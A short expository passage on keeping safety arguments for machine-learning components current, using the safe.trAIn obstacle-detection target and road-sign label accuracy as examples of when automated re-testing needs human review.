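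Requirements can also become outdated without any change to the model. The safe.trAIn project set a target of missing at most 1% of obstacles, based on the goal of performing as well overall as a human driver. Thomas and Conrad cite research suggesting that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, and argue that engineers should reconsider how they use drivers as a reference. New findings about drivers might justify a different target, but a pipeline that monitors changes in code and data would keep testing against 1%.

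Software can reasonably handle the low-impact claims if engineers judge a claim's impact by everything that depends on it. Every accuracy figure for the road-sign model relies on accurate labels, for example, so a claim about label accuracy has a high impact even though it may seem clerical. A sensible rule would let software repeat the tests after each change but require a person to review the argument whenever earlier evidence turns out to be wrong. The team also needs to review the argument regularly, because some of its assumptions can become false without triggering an alarm.
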